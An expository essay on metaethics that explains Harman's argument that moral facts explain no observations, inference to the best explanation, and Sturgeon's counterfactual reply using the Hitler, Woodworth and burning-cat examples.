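# Whether moral facts are needed to explain moral judgments, and inference to the best explanation in ethics

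## Moral facts, moral judgments and inference to the best explanation

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and how anyone could know it. One of its long-running disputes is about whether the moral features of the world, if it has any, help to explain what people think and do. Suppose a man on a railway platform twists a child's arm until the child screams, and a bystander judges at once that his act is wrong. Perhaps she judges this because the act is wrong and she can see that it is. Another explanation leaves out the wrongness. The bystander saw the arm and heard the scream, her parents had taught her to hate cruelty, and anyone with that upbringing would have thought the same, whether or not the word "wrong" refers to anything in the world.

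People believe in many things they cannot see because those things help to explain what they can see. In 1977, Gilbert Harman compared a physicist detecting a proton with a passer-by judging some children who are burning a cat, and argued that moral facts do not help to explain observations in this way. If the scream and the passer-by's upbringing fully explain the judgment, moral facts begin to look unnecessary. Whether Harman was right and what follows if he was are separate questions, and both depend on distinctions that are easy to miss.

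### The event of judging and its content

The word "judgment" can mean either the act of judging, which is an event in the bystander's mental life, or the content of the judgment, which is that the man's act is wrong. A Harvard lecture handout, *The Explanatory Argument for Nihilism* (2022), makes the same distinction for "observation" and adds that Harman's examples are about explaining the act of observing.

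An explanation of why the bystander judged the act wrong will mention eyes, attention and moral education, whereas an explanation of why the act is wrong will mention pain that the man had no good reason to inflict. The bystander might well offer "because he was hurting her" as either explanation, which is presumably why people confuse them. The judgment can also occur when its content is false. If the man was in fact a doctor putting back a dislocated elbow, the bystander misjudged him, but we can still ask why the bystander made that judgment. No one in the dispute denies that people make moral judgments, and even a philosopher who thinks that nothing is ever wrong still has to explain why people so often judge that things are.

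### Causal and constitutive explanation

Skow, in *Causal explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a causal explanation as an answer that gives information about causes. For example, the window broke because a ball hit it. Some good answers are not causal. Dasgupta (2017), in *Constitutive Explanation*, asks why there is a table here. One answer is that someone put it there yesterday. Another is that there are pieces of wood here in a table-like arrangement. Both can be correct, and they do not compete, because the first is about the table's history and the second is about what makes it the case now that there is a table. Dasgupta calls the second kind of answer a constitutive explanation. His other examples are that water is hot because its mean kinetic energy is high, and that a player has lost at chess because the king is in checkmate. The loss consists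 in the checkmate rather than being a later effect of it.

Timing is a fairly good guide to whether an explanation is causal or metaphysical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Explanation* contrasts two examples. A puddle disappears because warm air acts on it over a period of time. A cloak has a colour because it is green, and nothing happens between its being green and its having a colour.

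Moral theory is full of constitutive explanations. Fogal and Risberg, in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, say that moral inquiry aims partly to explain why right actions are right and wrong ones wrong, as well as to list which are which. "The act is wrong because it causes a child needless pain" is an attempt at such an explanation. But it explains a moral fact, while the dispute over the bystander is about whether a moral fact can explain something else.

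The phrase "moral explanation" can cover both explanations of moral facts and explanations of nonmoral ones. *Moral Explanations* gives several examples in which the explaining phrase contains a moral term: that the injustice of slavery contributed to its demise, that someone believes Hitler was depraved because he was depraved, and that it is right to flick the switch in the trolley case (where the switch diverts a runaway trolley from several people towards one) because this will lead to the morally best outcome. In the trolley example, one moral fact explains another. This won't persuade anyone who doubts that there are moral facts, because they will doubt both the fact being explained and the fact that explains it. The slavery and Hitler examples matter more to the present question because in them a moral fact is supposed to explain something that all parties accept, a historical event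 in one case and a belief in the other.

### The main views about moral facts

A moral fact, if there is one, is the fact that something has a moral property, for example that the man's act is wrong or that a certain law is unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) compares the claim that Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. Both appear to be claims that purport to report a fact and are true if things are that way. Moral realists accept this appearance and hold that some moral claims are true. Error theorists agree that moral claims purport to report facts but deny that there are any such facts. Non-cognitivists deny that moral claims purport to report facts at all.

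Many philosophers add to realism the claim that the basic moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks about them, and from here on "realism" includes that claim. The basic moral facts are those that, together with the non-moral facts, settle all the other moral facts. Those other facts can depend on what is in people's minds, and no sensible realist denies this. In *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, for example, Schechter notes that his friends' loathing of strawberry ice cream is part of why it would be better to bring vanilla to their party. Constructivists take moral truths to reflect commitments that people already have, so they are not realists on this definition, although some who consider themselves realists would include them.

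Realists disagree about what sort of property wrongness is. On one common conception, natural properties are those that play a role in the natural sciences, along with whatever reduces to them or holds wholly in virtue of them. Naturalist realists say that moral properties are natural. Reductive naturalists go further and identify moral properties with properties that can be described in other terms. Schechter's examples are that rightness just is maximising the satisfaction of preferences, or just is being what one's community would approve of if it were fully informed. A reductive naturalist can fairly easily explain the bystander's judgment by appeal to wrongness, because preferences and their frustration obviously explain much of what people think and do, and on this view rightness and wrongness are nothing over and above such things.

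In 1903 G. E. Moore argued that goodness is not a natural property, and for a long time philosophers thought he had refuted naturalism. His argument was that a person can grant that something has any given natural property, such as pleasantness, and still sensibly wonder whether it is good. By contrast, a person who grants that a figure is a triangle but wonders whether it has three sides has not understood the word "triangle". But the same reasoning would show that water is not H2O, since people who knew what "water" meant could once sensibly wonder whether it was H2O. Moore's question may show something about the meanings of moral words, but it does not by itself show that moral properties are not natural.

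Nonreductive naturalists, of whom Nicholas Sturgeon is the most prominent in this discussion, hold that moral properties are natural but not identical with any property describable in other terms. Philosophers of mind have a similar view. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that many who think the mind is physical allow that two people can feel the very same pain even if the electrochemical details differ between their brains. Injustice might likewise be one property that a caste system and a rigged court share, though they have little else in common. But if moral facts are an addition to the other natural facts, the nonreductive naturalist has to show, as Schechter remarks, that moral facts themselves explain something, and cannot simply rely on what preferences or pain explain.

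Schechter takes the label "robust realism" from David Enoch and applies it to a package of seven theses. According to these theses, moral sentences purport to represent facts, some attributions of moral properties are true, and the fundamental moral facts are independent of human minds, languages and practices. Only a few of the many coherent practices of moral assessment are correct, so a society that condemned gratuitous suffering except on Tuesdays would be making a mistake, not merely using "wrong" for a different property. Most of the moral beliefs that people hold on reflection are justified, and they are true more often than chance would predict. Finally, moral properties are not natural. Plausibly, natural phenomena have only natural causes, and the bystander's judging is a natural phenomenon. If so, the wrongness of the act did not cause her to judge it wrong. For the usual sort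 of robust realist, this conclusion follows from the view itself, independently of Harman's argument.

Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie hold, on Schechter's formulation, that every sentence attributing a basic moral property is false. On this view, "the man's act is wrong" is false and "no action is wrong" is true. People sometimes describe error theory as the view that all moral sentences are false, but this cannot be correct, because the negation of a false sentence is true. Moral talk, for the error theorist, is like talk about phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. Both are meant to report facts, but there are none to report. An error theorist must therefore explain the bystander's judgment without moral facts.

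Expressivism is the best-known form of non-cognitivism. Expressivists hold that a sincere moral claim expresses a state such as disapproval or commitment, which bears on what a person is motivated to do and is not, strictly, a belief about how things are. They can still call moral claims true if they adopt a minimalist account of truth, on which saying it is true that cruelty is wrong is only saying again that cruelty is wrong. They can speak of moral "facts" in the same sense. The philosopher Neil Sinclair argues that expressivists can also accept explanations with moral terms in the explaining phrase, such as the claim that the revolution of 1917 resulted from injustices suffered by the working classes. He concludes that the existence of such explanations cannot decide between expressivism and its rivals. If he is right, saying "she judged it wrong because it was wrong" does not make someone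 a realist.

### Supervenience

Almost all of these philosophers accept that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces the idea with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second act could not be right if it matched this one in every non-moral detail, including the sum, the method, the clients' trust in him, how he used the money, and all the consequences. Philosophers say that the moral supervenes on the non-moral, and they call the non-moral facts on which a particular moral fact supervenes its base facts. Moore had the idea by 1922, and R. M. Hare was using the word by 1952.

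On the usual, strong reading, the constraint ranges over all possible situations. A weaker version, limited to comparisons within a single possible world, would allow rightness to go with maximising happiness in one world and with exercising virtue in another, for no reason. It is also hard to say which properties belong in the base. For a reductive naturalist who identifies goodness with pleasantness, pleasantness is a moral property, so restricting the base to "non-moral" properties wrongly excludes it. A rough understanding of the base is enough for most purposes.

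Supervenience is a pattern of variation, and such a pattern can hold without one side being responsible for the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with arithmetic. Since 2 + 2 = 4 could not have been otherwise, there can be no difference in that fact without a difference in the colour of Sara's T-shirt, yet nobody supposes that her T-shirt makes it true. So to say that the wrongness of the man's act supervenes on the twisting, the pain and his motives is not yet to say that these make it wrong, which would be a constitutive explanation. Supervenience still poses a difficulty for the realist, because wherever there is wrongness there are also base facts. Anyone who offers the wrongness as an explanation of the bystander's judgment has to consider the possibility that the base facts alone explain it.

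### Inference to the best explanation

How would one decide whether to believe in the wrongness on such grounds? The relevant form of reasoning is inference to the best explanation, also known as abduction. Harman himself appears to have coined the longer name, in 1965, twelve years before he published his argument about the proton and the burning cat. Cabrera, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, gives an everyday instance. He sees a full six-pack of beer in his refrigerator on a Thursday morning, comes home late, and finds one bottle missing and nothing else. He infers that his wife, the only other person in the house, drank it. Setting out such inferences in steps, along lines that Cabrera traces to William Lycan and others, gives the following schema:

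1. There is some evidence, E.
2. Hypothesis H would, if true, explain E.
3. No available rival explains E as well as H does.
4. So, probably, H is true.

Inference runs in the opposite direction from explanation. If Cabrera's wife drank the missing bottle, that explains the gap in the six-pack, and the gap is evidence that she drank it. The conclusion includes "probably" because the premises do not guarantee it. New information can also undermine the support they give. If Cabrera learns that his wife was abroad all day, he should withdraw the inference, even though the bottle is still missing.

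Inference to the best explanation depends on what makes one explanation better than another. According to Harman's list, which *Inferring and Explaining* reproduces, a hypothesis is better if it is simpler, is more plausible, explains more, is less ad hoc, "and so forth". Philosophers call these features explanatory virtues. Cabrera's frivolous rival hypothesis, that beer-guzzling aliens burgled the house, would account for the missing bottle. But it is less simple, because it brings in a new kind of creature where a known resident will do. It also doesn't fit with what anyone knows about burglars, and it needs an ad hoc assumption, made only to save the hypothesis, about why the aliens took a single bottle and left the rest. If there is also an empty bottle by the sink and a second glass on the draining board, the hypothesis about the wife has greater scope, because it explains those as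 well.

When one explanation is so clearly better than another, nobody needs a theory of the explanatory virtues to choose between them, but in closer cases the lack of a theory is a real handicap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) acknowledges that none of these virtues is particularly well understood at present, although there is formal work on simplicity and coherence. This matters for ethics because the case against moral facts relies heavily on simplicity. An explanation of the bystander's judgment that uses only pain, perception and upbringing involves fewer kinds of fact than one that adds wrongness.

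Bas van Fraassen raised the more general worry that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot, because nobody has thought of the true one. Peter Lipton and Alan Musgrave reply that the best explanation must also be good enough in its own right, and Stathis Psillos adds that background knowledge usually narrows the options to serious candidates. Adding "or something else explains it" to the list does not remove the worry, because such a catch-all is hardly informative and would rank very low as an explanation. The same standard applies to both sides in ethics. "Something other than moral facts explains the judgment" becomes a rival hypothesis only when somebody specifies the psychology.

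Inference to the best explanation is a respectable way to reach conclusions about things no one has observed. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an unseen eighth planet as the best explanation, and astronomers soon found Neptune. A moral realist would have a strong case if they could show that moral facts explain moral judgments in the way that Neptune explained the orbit of Uranus.

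Inference to the best explanation permits belief in things that explain the evidence well, but it does not forbid belief in things that explain nothing. So even if moral facts explain none of the evidence, it takes a further principle to conclude that nobody is justified in believing in them. Schechter describes this principle, the explanatory requirement, as something like the converse of inference to the best explanation. Someone could accept every ordinary use of inference to the best explanation, in everyday life and in science, and still reject the explanatory requirement on the ground that some beliefs are justified in other ways, perhaps by intuition or by being among the beliefs with which any inquiry has to begin.

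## Harman's argument that moral facts explain no observation

In *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality*, Harman (1977) asks whether anyone can test moral principles the way scientists test theories. He considers the principle that, if you must choose between five people living while one dies and one living while five die, you should always choose the first. Suppose a doctor can save either the most badly injured of six accident victims or the other five. It seems right to save the five, as the principle recommends. Now suppose a doctor has five patients who each need a different organ, and a healthy man with the right tissue type is in the hospital for routine tests. The principle implies that the doctor ought to cut him up and distribute his organs, but surely she ought not to, so the principle has failed a test.

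These are thought experiments. Physicists use thought experiments too, comparing a hypothesis with their sense of what would happen, which comes from long work with current theory. But physicists can also test a hypothesis in the laboratory, and Harman asks whether ethics has anything equivalent.

Someone who comes round a corner and sees children pour petrol on a cat and set fire to it can see that they are doing wrong without having to work it out. Harman would count this as an observation even though she brings her moral views with her, because he thinks that all observation depends on theory. To observe something is to form a belief, and forming a belief requires concepts. Even to see that children are burning a cat, the onlooker has to know something about the stages of human life, animals and fire. If an observation is any opinion that results directly from perception, then people make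 moral observations all the time. When such an observation conflicts with a principle they hold, they have the same choice as a scientist, either to revise the principle or to decide that they observed badly.

### The proton and the cat

According to Harman, the difference appears when we ask why the observation occurred. A physicist watching a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which a charged particle leaves a visible trail, sees a trail and thinks at once, "There goes a proton." He thinks this because a proton passed through the chamber and caused the trail, which reflected light to his eye. His scientific training and beliefs about the apparatus, which Harman calls his psychological "set", then led him to judge that he was seeing a proton. The physical theory he is testing belongs at the start of this chain because it explains why there was a proton there.

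Each link helps to explain the next, so the physicist's judgment is evidence for the proton and, through the proton, for the theory. Harman adds that the judgment would be no evidence for a proton if the physicist's psychological set explained it equally well without one. For example, if a physicist were so eager for a result that he reported a proton whenever he saw a scratch on the glass, his eagerness would explain his reports, and his colleagues would have no good reason to record a proton because of them.

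The onlooker's judgment also has a causal history. The children pour the petrol and light it, light from the scene reaches her eyes, and she recognises what they are doing. She has a moral sensibility, which Harman describes as a set of more or less well articulated moral principles, perhaps acquired through her upbringing. Burning a cat for fun violates those principles, and she thinks, "That's wrong." This causal account seems complete without including the wrongness of the act. To explain her judgment, we need to assume that the children really are burning a cat and that she sees them do it, but we don't seem to need to assume that burning a cat really is wrong.

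The principle that it is wrong to cause unnecessary suffering may explain why the children's act is wrong, much as physical theory explains why there is a proton in the chamber. But the proton causes the trail, whereas the wrongness of the act doesn't cause anything that the onlooker sees or hears, such as the flames or the cat's cries. Harman says that the wrongness seems to explain neither the act nor the onlooker's observing it. He can find no way for the rightness or wrongness of a situation to affect anyone's perceptual apparatus.

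Psychology helps explain both the onlooker's judgment and the physicist's. A layman looking at the same trail, without the physicist's training, would not have thought of protons. So the onlooker's upbringing is not what disqualifies her judgment as evidence. Harman's claim is that her psychology and the non-moral facts are enough to explain her judgment, while explaining the physicist's also requires the proton.

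Harman's claim has to be comparative: for any explanation of the onlooker's judgment that includes moral facts, some explanation without them is at least as good. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) point out that if the mere existence of an explanation without moral facts supported scepticism about them, scepticism about physical facts would be equally well supported. One can explain the physicist's judgment without protons, for instance by supposing that he hallucinated the trail, but the explanation with the proton is much better.

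### The two senses of "observation"

Harman anticipates the objection that a moral principle can explain an observation, since the onlooker observed that the children's act was wrong, and the principle that unnecessary suffering is wrong explains why it was. He replies that "observation" is ambiguous in the same way as "judgment". It can mean what the onlooker observed, that the act is wrong, or her thinking "That's wrong." A moral principle might explain why the act is wrong, but it does not appear to explain why she had the thought.

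Harman allows that the content of an observation can be evidence of a sort. If this act is wrong, that supports the principle that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong, and the judgment about Room 306 counts against the principle about saving five in the same way. But only someone who already grants that the act is wrong can use this evidence, and whether there are any such facts is the question at issue, though nobody disputes that the onlooker had the thought. The physicist is in a better position, because someone who doubted that protons exist would still have to admit that the physicist judged there to be one, and would then have to explain why. Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism*, distinguishes "judgings" from "judgeds" and notes that Harman makes a theory's confirmation depend on the judging, not simply on its content.

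In both cases, a background theory gives the observer a reason for a particular judgment. Someone who already accepts the physical theory can treat the vapour trail as a sign of a proton, and someone who already accepts that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong can treat the sight of the burning cat as a sign of wrongdoing. This similarity makes the difference between the cases easy to miss. The physicist's observing also supports the physical theory, because the theory helps to explain it, whereas on Harman's view the onlooker's observing gives no such support to the moral principle.

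Suppose the children are perverse and burn the cat because it is wrong. Harman thinks the wrongness probably only seems to explain their act, and therefore what the onlooker sees. Their belief that the act is wrong explains it, and they could have that belief whether or not it was true. Koons (2000), in *Do Normative Facts Need to Explain?*, agrees with Harman about explanations of this form. He thinks "I returned the wallet because it was the right thing to do" is a loose way of saying that I returned it because I believed it was the right thing to do. Beliefs about things that do not exist can cause actions. For example, a man who believes that tiny unicorns dance on his forehead at night and give him headaches may grease his head so that they lose their footing.

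This reply depends on Harman's earlier claim that moral facts do not explain moral beliefs, and it gives that claim no separate support. The physicist writes "proton" in his notebook because he believes that a proton went by, and he would write it even if the belief were false. The proton still helps to explain what he writes, because it explains his belief. In the same way, if the wrongness of burning cats helped to explain why the children believe it is wrong, it would help to explain their act through that belief. The reply does show that perverse children are no easier a case for the realist than the shocked onlooker.

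Harman allows scientific hypotheses to be tested against observation indirectly. The evidence for some hypotheses about black holes is indirect, for example, because no signal comes from inside a black hole. He treats mathematics as another indirect case, since physicists use it to explain what they observe. He contrasts science as a whole, which connects with people's observings somewhere, with ethics, which as far as he can tell does not connect with them anywhere.

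### The argument in premises

At the start of his second chapter Harman gathers this into a short argument, which with its assumption written out is:

1. We can have evidence for hypotheses of a given sort only if hypotheses of that sort sometimes help to explain why we observe what we observe.
2. Moral hypotheses never help to explain why we observe anything.
3. So we have no evidence for our moral opinions.

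The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The evidential premise (1) is a version of the explanatory requirement and doesn't mention morality. The proton and cat examples give the explanatory premise (2) only modest support. Two examples cannot establish that moral hypotheses *never* explain an observation, and Harman repeatedly qualifies his claims with "seems" and "apparently". He is in effect challenging the realist to produce an observation that moral facts do explain. Nicholas Sturgeon took up the challenge by asking whether the onlooker would still have judged the act wrong if it had not been wrong.

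Harman's argument needs a broader premise than the word "observe" suggests. The lecture handout *The Explanatory Argument for Nihilism* points out that in Harman's sense a person can "observe" something false, since an observation is only a belief that perception directly produces. It adds that a realist could answer Harman without mentioning moral observations, by showing that moral facts explain either a belief about an imagined case, such as the one about Room 306, where nobody perceives anything, or some observation with no moral content. The explanatory premise therefore has to be that moral facts do not help to explain any non-moral fact. This is a much stronger claim than the one about the onlooker, because it also covers events such as wars and revolutions.

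The last step in the handout's reconstruction goes from the claim that there is no evidence for any moral fact to the claim that there are no moral facts. This step needs a further premise. Nobody has evidence that the number of grains of sand on Brighton beach is even, but it does not follow that the number is odd. Harman does not take this step, though he thinks the argument obliges us to consider it.

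### Extreme and moderate nihilism

In Harman's usage, a nihilist denies both that there are moral facts or truths and that anyone has moral knowledge. Nihilism clearly has the advantage of accounting for why moral facts fail to explain observations, since what does not exist cannot explain anything, but this advantage is smaller than it looks. Robust realists usually hold that moral facts exist but cause nothing, so on their view too we should expect moral facts to play no part in causing observations.

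An extreme nihilist holds that nothing is ever right or wrong, just or unjust, and that people should give up morality, as an atheist gives up religion. On this view, slavery was not unjust and there is nothing wrong with murdering your father. Harman admits these conclusions are hard to accept, but he does not think this refutes nihilism, because people once found it hard to accept that the earth was round.

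A moderate nihilist holds that moral judgments are meant to express feelings or issue something like commands, not to describe the world. Exclamations like "Alas!" and orders like "Close the door!" are not meant to explain observations, and the moderate nihilist thinks Harman's argument counts against morality only if we wrongly expect moral judgments to explain them. On this view, since we disapprove of slavery, we can still call it wrong. Moderate nihilism departs less from common sense than extreme nihilism does, but it still departs from it. If a friend says that a kidnapping was wrong, you may answer "That's true", and people say things like "I know I shouldn't break my promise". Taken at face value, both remarks contradict the view that there is no moral truth or knowledge.

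These positions are rough precursors of the error theory and expressivism described in the previous section. But an error theorist need not want to abolish morality, and many expressivists today are willing to speak of moral truth.

### Reduction as a way out

Harman himself objects that the argument's evidential premise is too strong. Hypotheses about the average American citizen never help to explain why we observe anything about a particular American. We still have plenty of evidence about the average citizen, because facts about him are definable in terms of facts about citizens, which do explain observations. So we can have evidence for facts that don't themselves explain observations, provided they reduce to facts that do. *The Nature of Morality* leaves this reply open to the realist, and *Truth and explanation in ethics* (2012) includes it in the statement of Harman's position: moral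 claims remain open to doubt unless observation can confirm them or moral facts reduce to facts that observation can confirm.

Harman thinks this kind of reduction is plausible for many evaluations outside morality. A good watch does what watches are for. Its being good may not explain why it always agrees with the time announced on the radio, but its keeping accurate time does, and perhaps its being good consists in facts like that. A good heart pumps blood without faltering, and a good meal satisfies an interest in nourishment or taste. More generally, something is good to the extent that it satisfies the relevant interests, and whether it does is a matter of fact. If moral goodness and wrongness were similar, there would be moral facts and they would be facts of nature, a view Harman calls ethical naturalism.

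The difficulty is that interests conflict in moral cases. If the doctor cuts up the man in Room 306, she answers to the interests of five people, and if she leaves him alone, she answers to his. The moral question is what she ought to do given all these interests, and the formula about relevant interests provides no way to decide. One could stipulate that an act "ought" to be done whenever it maximises the satisfaction of interests. This is precise, but it implies that the doctor ought to cut the man up, which is exactly what people mean to deny when they say that she ought not to. Harman thinks such a stipulation replaces moral facts rather than reducing them, and anyone who openly adopted it would in effect be an extreme nihilist.

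Harman uses the example of colour to show that a reduction can be credible without being precise. Scientists may one day explain all colour perception in terms of surfaces, light and the nervous system, without mentioning colours. We would then conclude that facts about colour are somehow reducible to these other facts, even if nobody could say exactly how, rather than that nothing is coloured. We would also still find it useful to mention colours. For example, we might say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue, a simple explanation that would become much more complicated if we put it in terms of surfaces and wavelengths.

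Harman's argument allows two reasons for accepting facts that fundamental explanations leave out. We accept facts about colour because we cannot conveniently do without them in practice, even though we have no precise reduction of them. Facts about the average citizen don't help explain what we observe, but we accept them because we can define them precisely. According to Harman, neither reason seems to apply to moral facts. No one has a simple and precise definition of them in natural terms, and it never seems useful, even in practice, to explain someone's moral observations by what is actually right or wrong. It always seems more accurate to mention the person's moral views. He concludes that it remains "problematic" whether we have any reason to suppose that there are moral facts. He does not conclude that there are none, and he says that we are in no position to assume that nihilism is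 correct.

Koons draws a different lesson from a similar example. "The average American mother has 2.3 children" is true, he says, although there is no such thing as the average American mother, so a way of talking can yield truths even if the things it appears to mention explain nothing and do not exist. He is right about this, but the example gives us no reason to think that any moral claim is true. We are confident that the sentence about mothers is true because we know how to work it out by counting mothers and children, and no one has an equally clear procedure for "the doctor ought not to cut him up". Koons looks for a reason to think moral claims are true elsewhere, in the practical value of moral practice.

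### Schechter's version of the explanatory requirement

If the evidential premise is too strong as Harman first states it, his critics and defenders need a better one. Pust attributes to Harman the principle that a person may justifiably believe only claims reporting that she made certain judgments and claims that form part of the best explanation of her making them. This principle is even stronger, and Pust constructs it in order to attack it. Schechter instead looks for the most defensible version. He starts from the principle that we are justified in believing in objects of some kind only if their existence plays a role in the best explanation of the relevant observations, and makes three changes to it.

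The original principle concerns objects, but morality does not obviously involve special moral objects. A person who believes that burning the cat was wrong believes in the children, the cat, the burning, and a property that the burning has. Schechter therefore extends the principle to properties and relations, such as wrongness or being morally better than something.

He next argues that it would be arbitrary to require moral facts to explain *moral* observations in particular. If wrongness helped to explain a riot, that would do just as well, provided the riot was part of our total evidence. And a claim that is itself part of our evidence doesn't need to explain anything. For example, the physicist is entitled to believe that he saw a trail without first showing that his seeing it explains something else.

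Schechter's last and most important change is to treat the requirement as a principle about *revising* beliefs. Some beliefs may be justified without any inference to the best explanation, which a principle that only explanation can justify a belief would ignore. Harman himself, in later work, gave a privileged status to the beliefs a person starts an inquiry with. A child may reasonably believe that a spirit lives down the well because her parents told her so. Once she learns that the voice she hears is her own echo, and that nothing else she knows of needs a spirit to explain it, she should stop believing in the spirit.

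With these changes, the principle that moral facts must "earn their keep", as Schechter puts it, is roughly as follows. Any initial justification we had for believing that there are objects of a certain kind, or that something has a certain property, is defeated if two conditions hold. The first is that we are justified in thinking that the best explanation of our total evidence doesn't involve such objects or anything that has the property. The second is that the evidence doesn't itself entail that there are such objects or that something has the property.

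The resulting argument has more premises than Harman's. Its premises are that moral facts are not part of our direct evidence, and that they are not part of the best explanation of our moral beliefs or of anything else in our evidence. Its conclusion is that we are not justified in believing in moral facts. The premise about direct evidence is barely noticeable in Harman's own presentation, because he takes evidence to consist of facts about people's acts of observing. A realist who thinks that some simple moral truths are among our evidence will reject this premise, and Schechter regards this as a promising reply.

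The refined argument threatens reductive naturalists less than other realists. They identify rightness with a natural property, such as the satisfaction of preferences, that already has an explanatory role, and rightness needs no further role. A separate problem, which Schechter notes, is that they may still have to explain why this natural property rather than another matters so much in our thought and talk.

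Robust realists face the most difficulty. They ask us to accept a wholly new kind of fact, which plausibly takes more justification than adding one more natural fact to the many we already recognise. They also believe that moral facts do not cause natural events, so they cannot justify belief in moral facts as we justify belief in protons, by citing observations that protons help cause. They can instead look for another explanatory role for moral facts, count some moral facts as evidence, or reject the explanatory requirement. Like robust realists who accept that requirement, nonreductive naturalists must show that moral facts explain something, but their view allows moral facts to be causes. They can therefore accept the requirement and dispute Harman's claim that the wrongness of burning the cat has nothing to do with the onlooker's thinking it wrong.

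## Whether judgments would differ if the moral facts differed

Harman holds that whether the onlooker's judgment is true is irrelevant to explaining why she made it. If he is right, she would presumably have thought that burning the cat was wrong even if it had not been wrong. Nicholas Sturgeon argues instead, in his 1985 reply to Harman, *Moral Explanations*, that people would often have judged differently if the moral facts had been different, and that moral facts are therefore relevant to explaining their judgments.

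### The counterfactual test

Sturgeon relies on a principle that MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* quotes from his paper. If something is completely irrelevant to why an event happened, the event would have happened without it, and we could have explained the event equally well. We can therefore test whether a fact is relevant by asking whether the event would still have happened without it. If no proton had passed through the cloud chamber, there would have been no trail and the physicist would not have reported a proton, so the proton is relevant to his report.

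Passing the counterfactual test can show that a fact explains something, but failing it doesn't show that the fact explains nothing. If Ann's stone breaks a window just before Ben's would have, Ann's stone explains the break, even though the window would have broken without it. A moral fact that fails the test might likewise still explain something. Sturgeon's argument relies on examples in which moral facts pass the test.

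Passing the counterfactual test also shows less than Harman demanded, which was a moral explanation better than any non-moral one. A fact can be relevant to an event even if the best explanation of the event leaves it out. In "Moral Explanations Defended" (in Dreier, ed., *Contemporary Debates in Moral Theory*, 2006), Sturgeon defends a lower standard, on which a moral explanation need only be reasonable to believe. Different explanations suit different purposes, and a moral explanation of an event is usually compatible with a non-moral one, in which case we can believe both.

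### Hitler, Woodworth and the cat

Sturgeon says that Hitler would never have ordered the murder of the Jews if he had not been depraved. To imagine him without the depravity, we have to imagine him without the racism, paranoia and self-aggrandisement that led him to give the orders. If he had not given them, we would probably not have judged him depraved. His depravity thus helps to explain our belief about him by helping to explain what he did.

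Sturgeon's second example is the Donner Party, a group of emigrants trapped by snow in the Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846–47. A naval officer, Midshipman Woodworth, was supposed to lead a rescue, but many of the emigrants died. The historian Bernard DeVoto concluded that Woodworth was "just no damned good". Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) lists Woodworth's faults: he was vain and indecisive, did not follow through on his commitments, and was indifferent to the people he was meant to help. According to Sturgeon, Woodworth's being no good helps to explain both why so many died and why DeVoto thought so badly of him. A better man would have tried harder to reach the emigrants, more of them would have lived, and DeVoto would have had no reason to condemn him.

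If the snow was so deep that even the best officer in the navy would have saved no one else, the deaths would have happened anyway, and Woodworth's character would fail the test as an explanation of them. A historian could settle this by looking at the weather and the routes. But the objection applies only to this one explanation, and gives no general reason to think that bad character explains nothing.

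Depravity and fecklessness are character traits that people have before they act, and we regularly cite such traits as causes of what people do. The wrongness of burning a cat is different, since it belongs to the act and does not exist beforehand. Sturgeon nevertheless thinks that it passes the test. The act is wrong because it is intensely and pointlessly cruel, so if it had not been wrong, it would not have been cruel in that way. The children might have been stroking the cat, for example, and then the onlooker would not have thought they were doing wrong.

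Supervenience guarantees that if the act had not been wrong, something non-moral about the act or its circumstances would have been different, but not that the onlooker would have noticed. If the children had been burning a lifelike dummy for a school film, they would have done nothing wrong, but she might still have judged as she did. Sturgeon therefore also needs to claim that she would have seen the difference in the relevant situation, which is the one most like the actual situation except that the act is not wrong. This is plausible for the cat, because the obvious way for the children to have done no wrong is for them not to have set fire to it.

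Whether a particular person's judgment passes is therefore an empirical matter. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Sturgeon describe someone who hates children and assumes that any children having fun are up to no good. He would have condemned the children for stroking the cat too, so the wrongness of what they did does not help explain his judgment. Nick Zangwill, whose chapter accompanies Sturgeon's in Dreier, raises a similar doubt about Hitler. Sturgeon says that "we" would not have thought Hitler depraved if he hadn't been, and Zangwill asks whether "we" includes pre-war Germans. What people would have thought of a different Hitler depends on their moral commitments, and someone who considered compassion a vice might have thought worse of a kinder man. This is a good reason not to generalise about everyone, but Sturgeon can accept it. Harman said that moral facts never help to explain a moral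 judgment, so a few people who can tell cruelty from kindness would be enough to refute him.

### Relying on moral beliefs

Harman might say that Sturgeon has imagined the wrong situation. We should keep everything non-moral as it was, including the petrol, the flames and the children's motives, and suppose only that the act was not wrong. The onlooker would surely have reacted the same way. Sturgeon agrees, but he points out that the same is true of the physicist. If the same trail had appeared in the chamber with no proton there, because the physicist's theory about what such trails indicate was badly mistaken, he would still have thought, "There goes a proton."

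We count protons as relevant to what physicists report because we trust physical theory, which implies that without the proton there would have been no trail. Sturgeon argues that we may likewise rely on our moral belief that for an act like this not to have been wrong, it would have had to lack the cruelty. The proton and the wrongness both pass the test if we may rely on our background beliefs, and both fail if we may not. Either way, Harman does not get the contrast he wanted between physics and ethics.

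Sturgeon has used a moral belief to reach this result, and someone who doubts that anything is wrong will not accept that belief. Whether he has begged the question depends on what he is trying to establish. Harman argued that moral facts, if there were any, would do nothing to explain our judgments. He did not assume that there are none, so it is fair to assess his argument by supposing that there are moral facts and that they are roughly as we take them to be. A critic might answer that we cannot suppose this because our moral beliefs are probably false. But the critic then needs a separate reason for thinking them false, and the case against moral facts would rest on that reason rather than on the argument from explanation. Viggiano (2007) reports in *Moral Explanations and Ethical Naturalism* that Sturgeon thinks the only sceptical argument with any independent weight is the one from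 the difficulty of settling moral disagreements.

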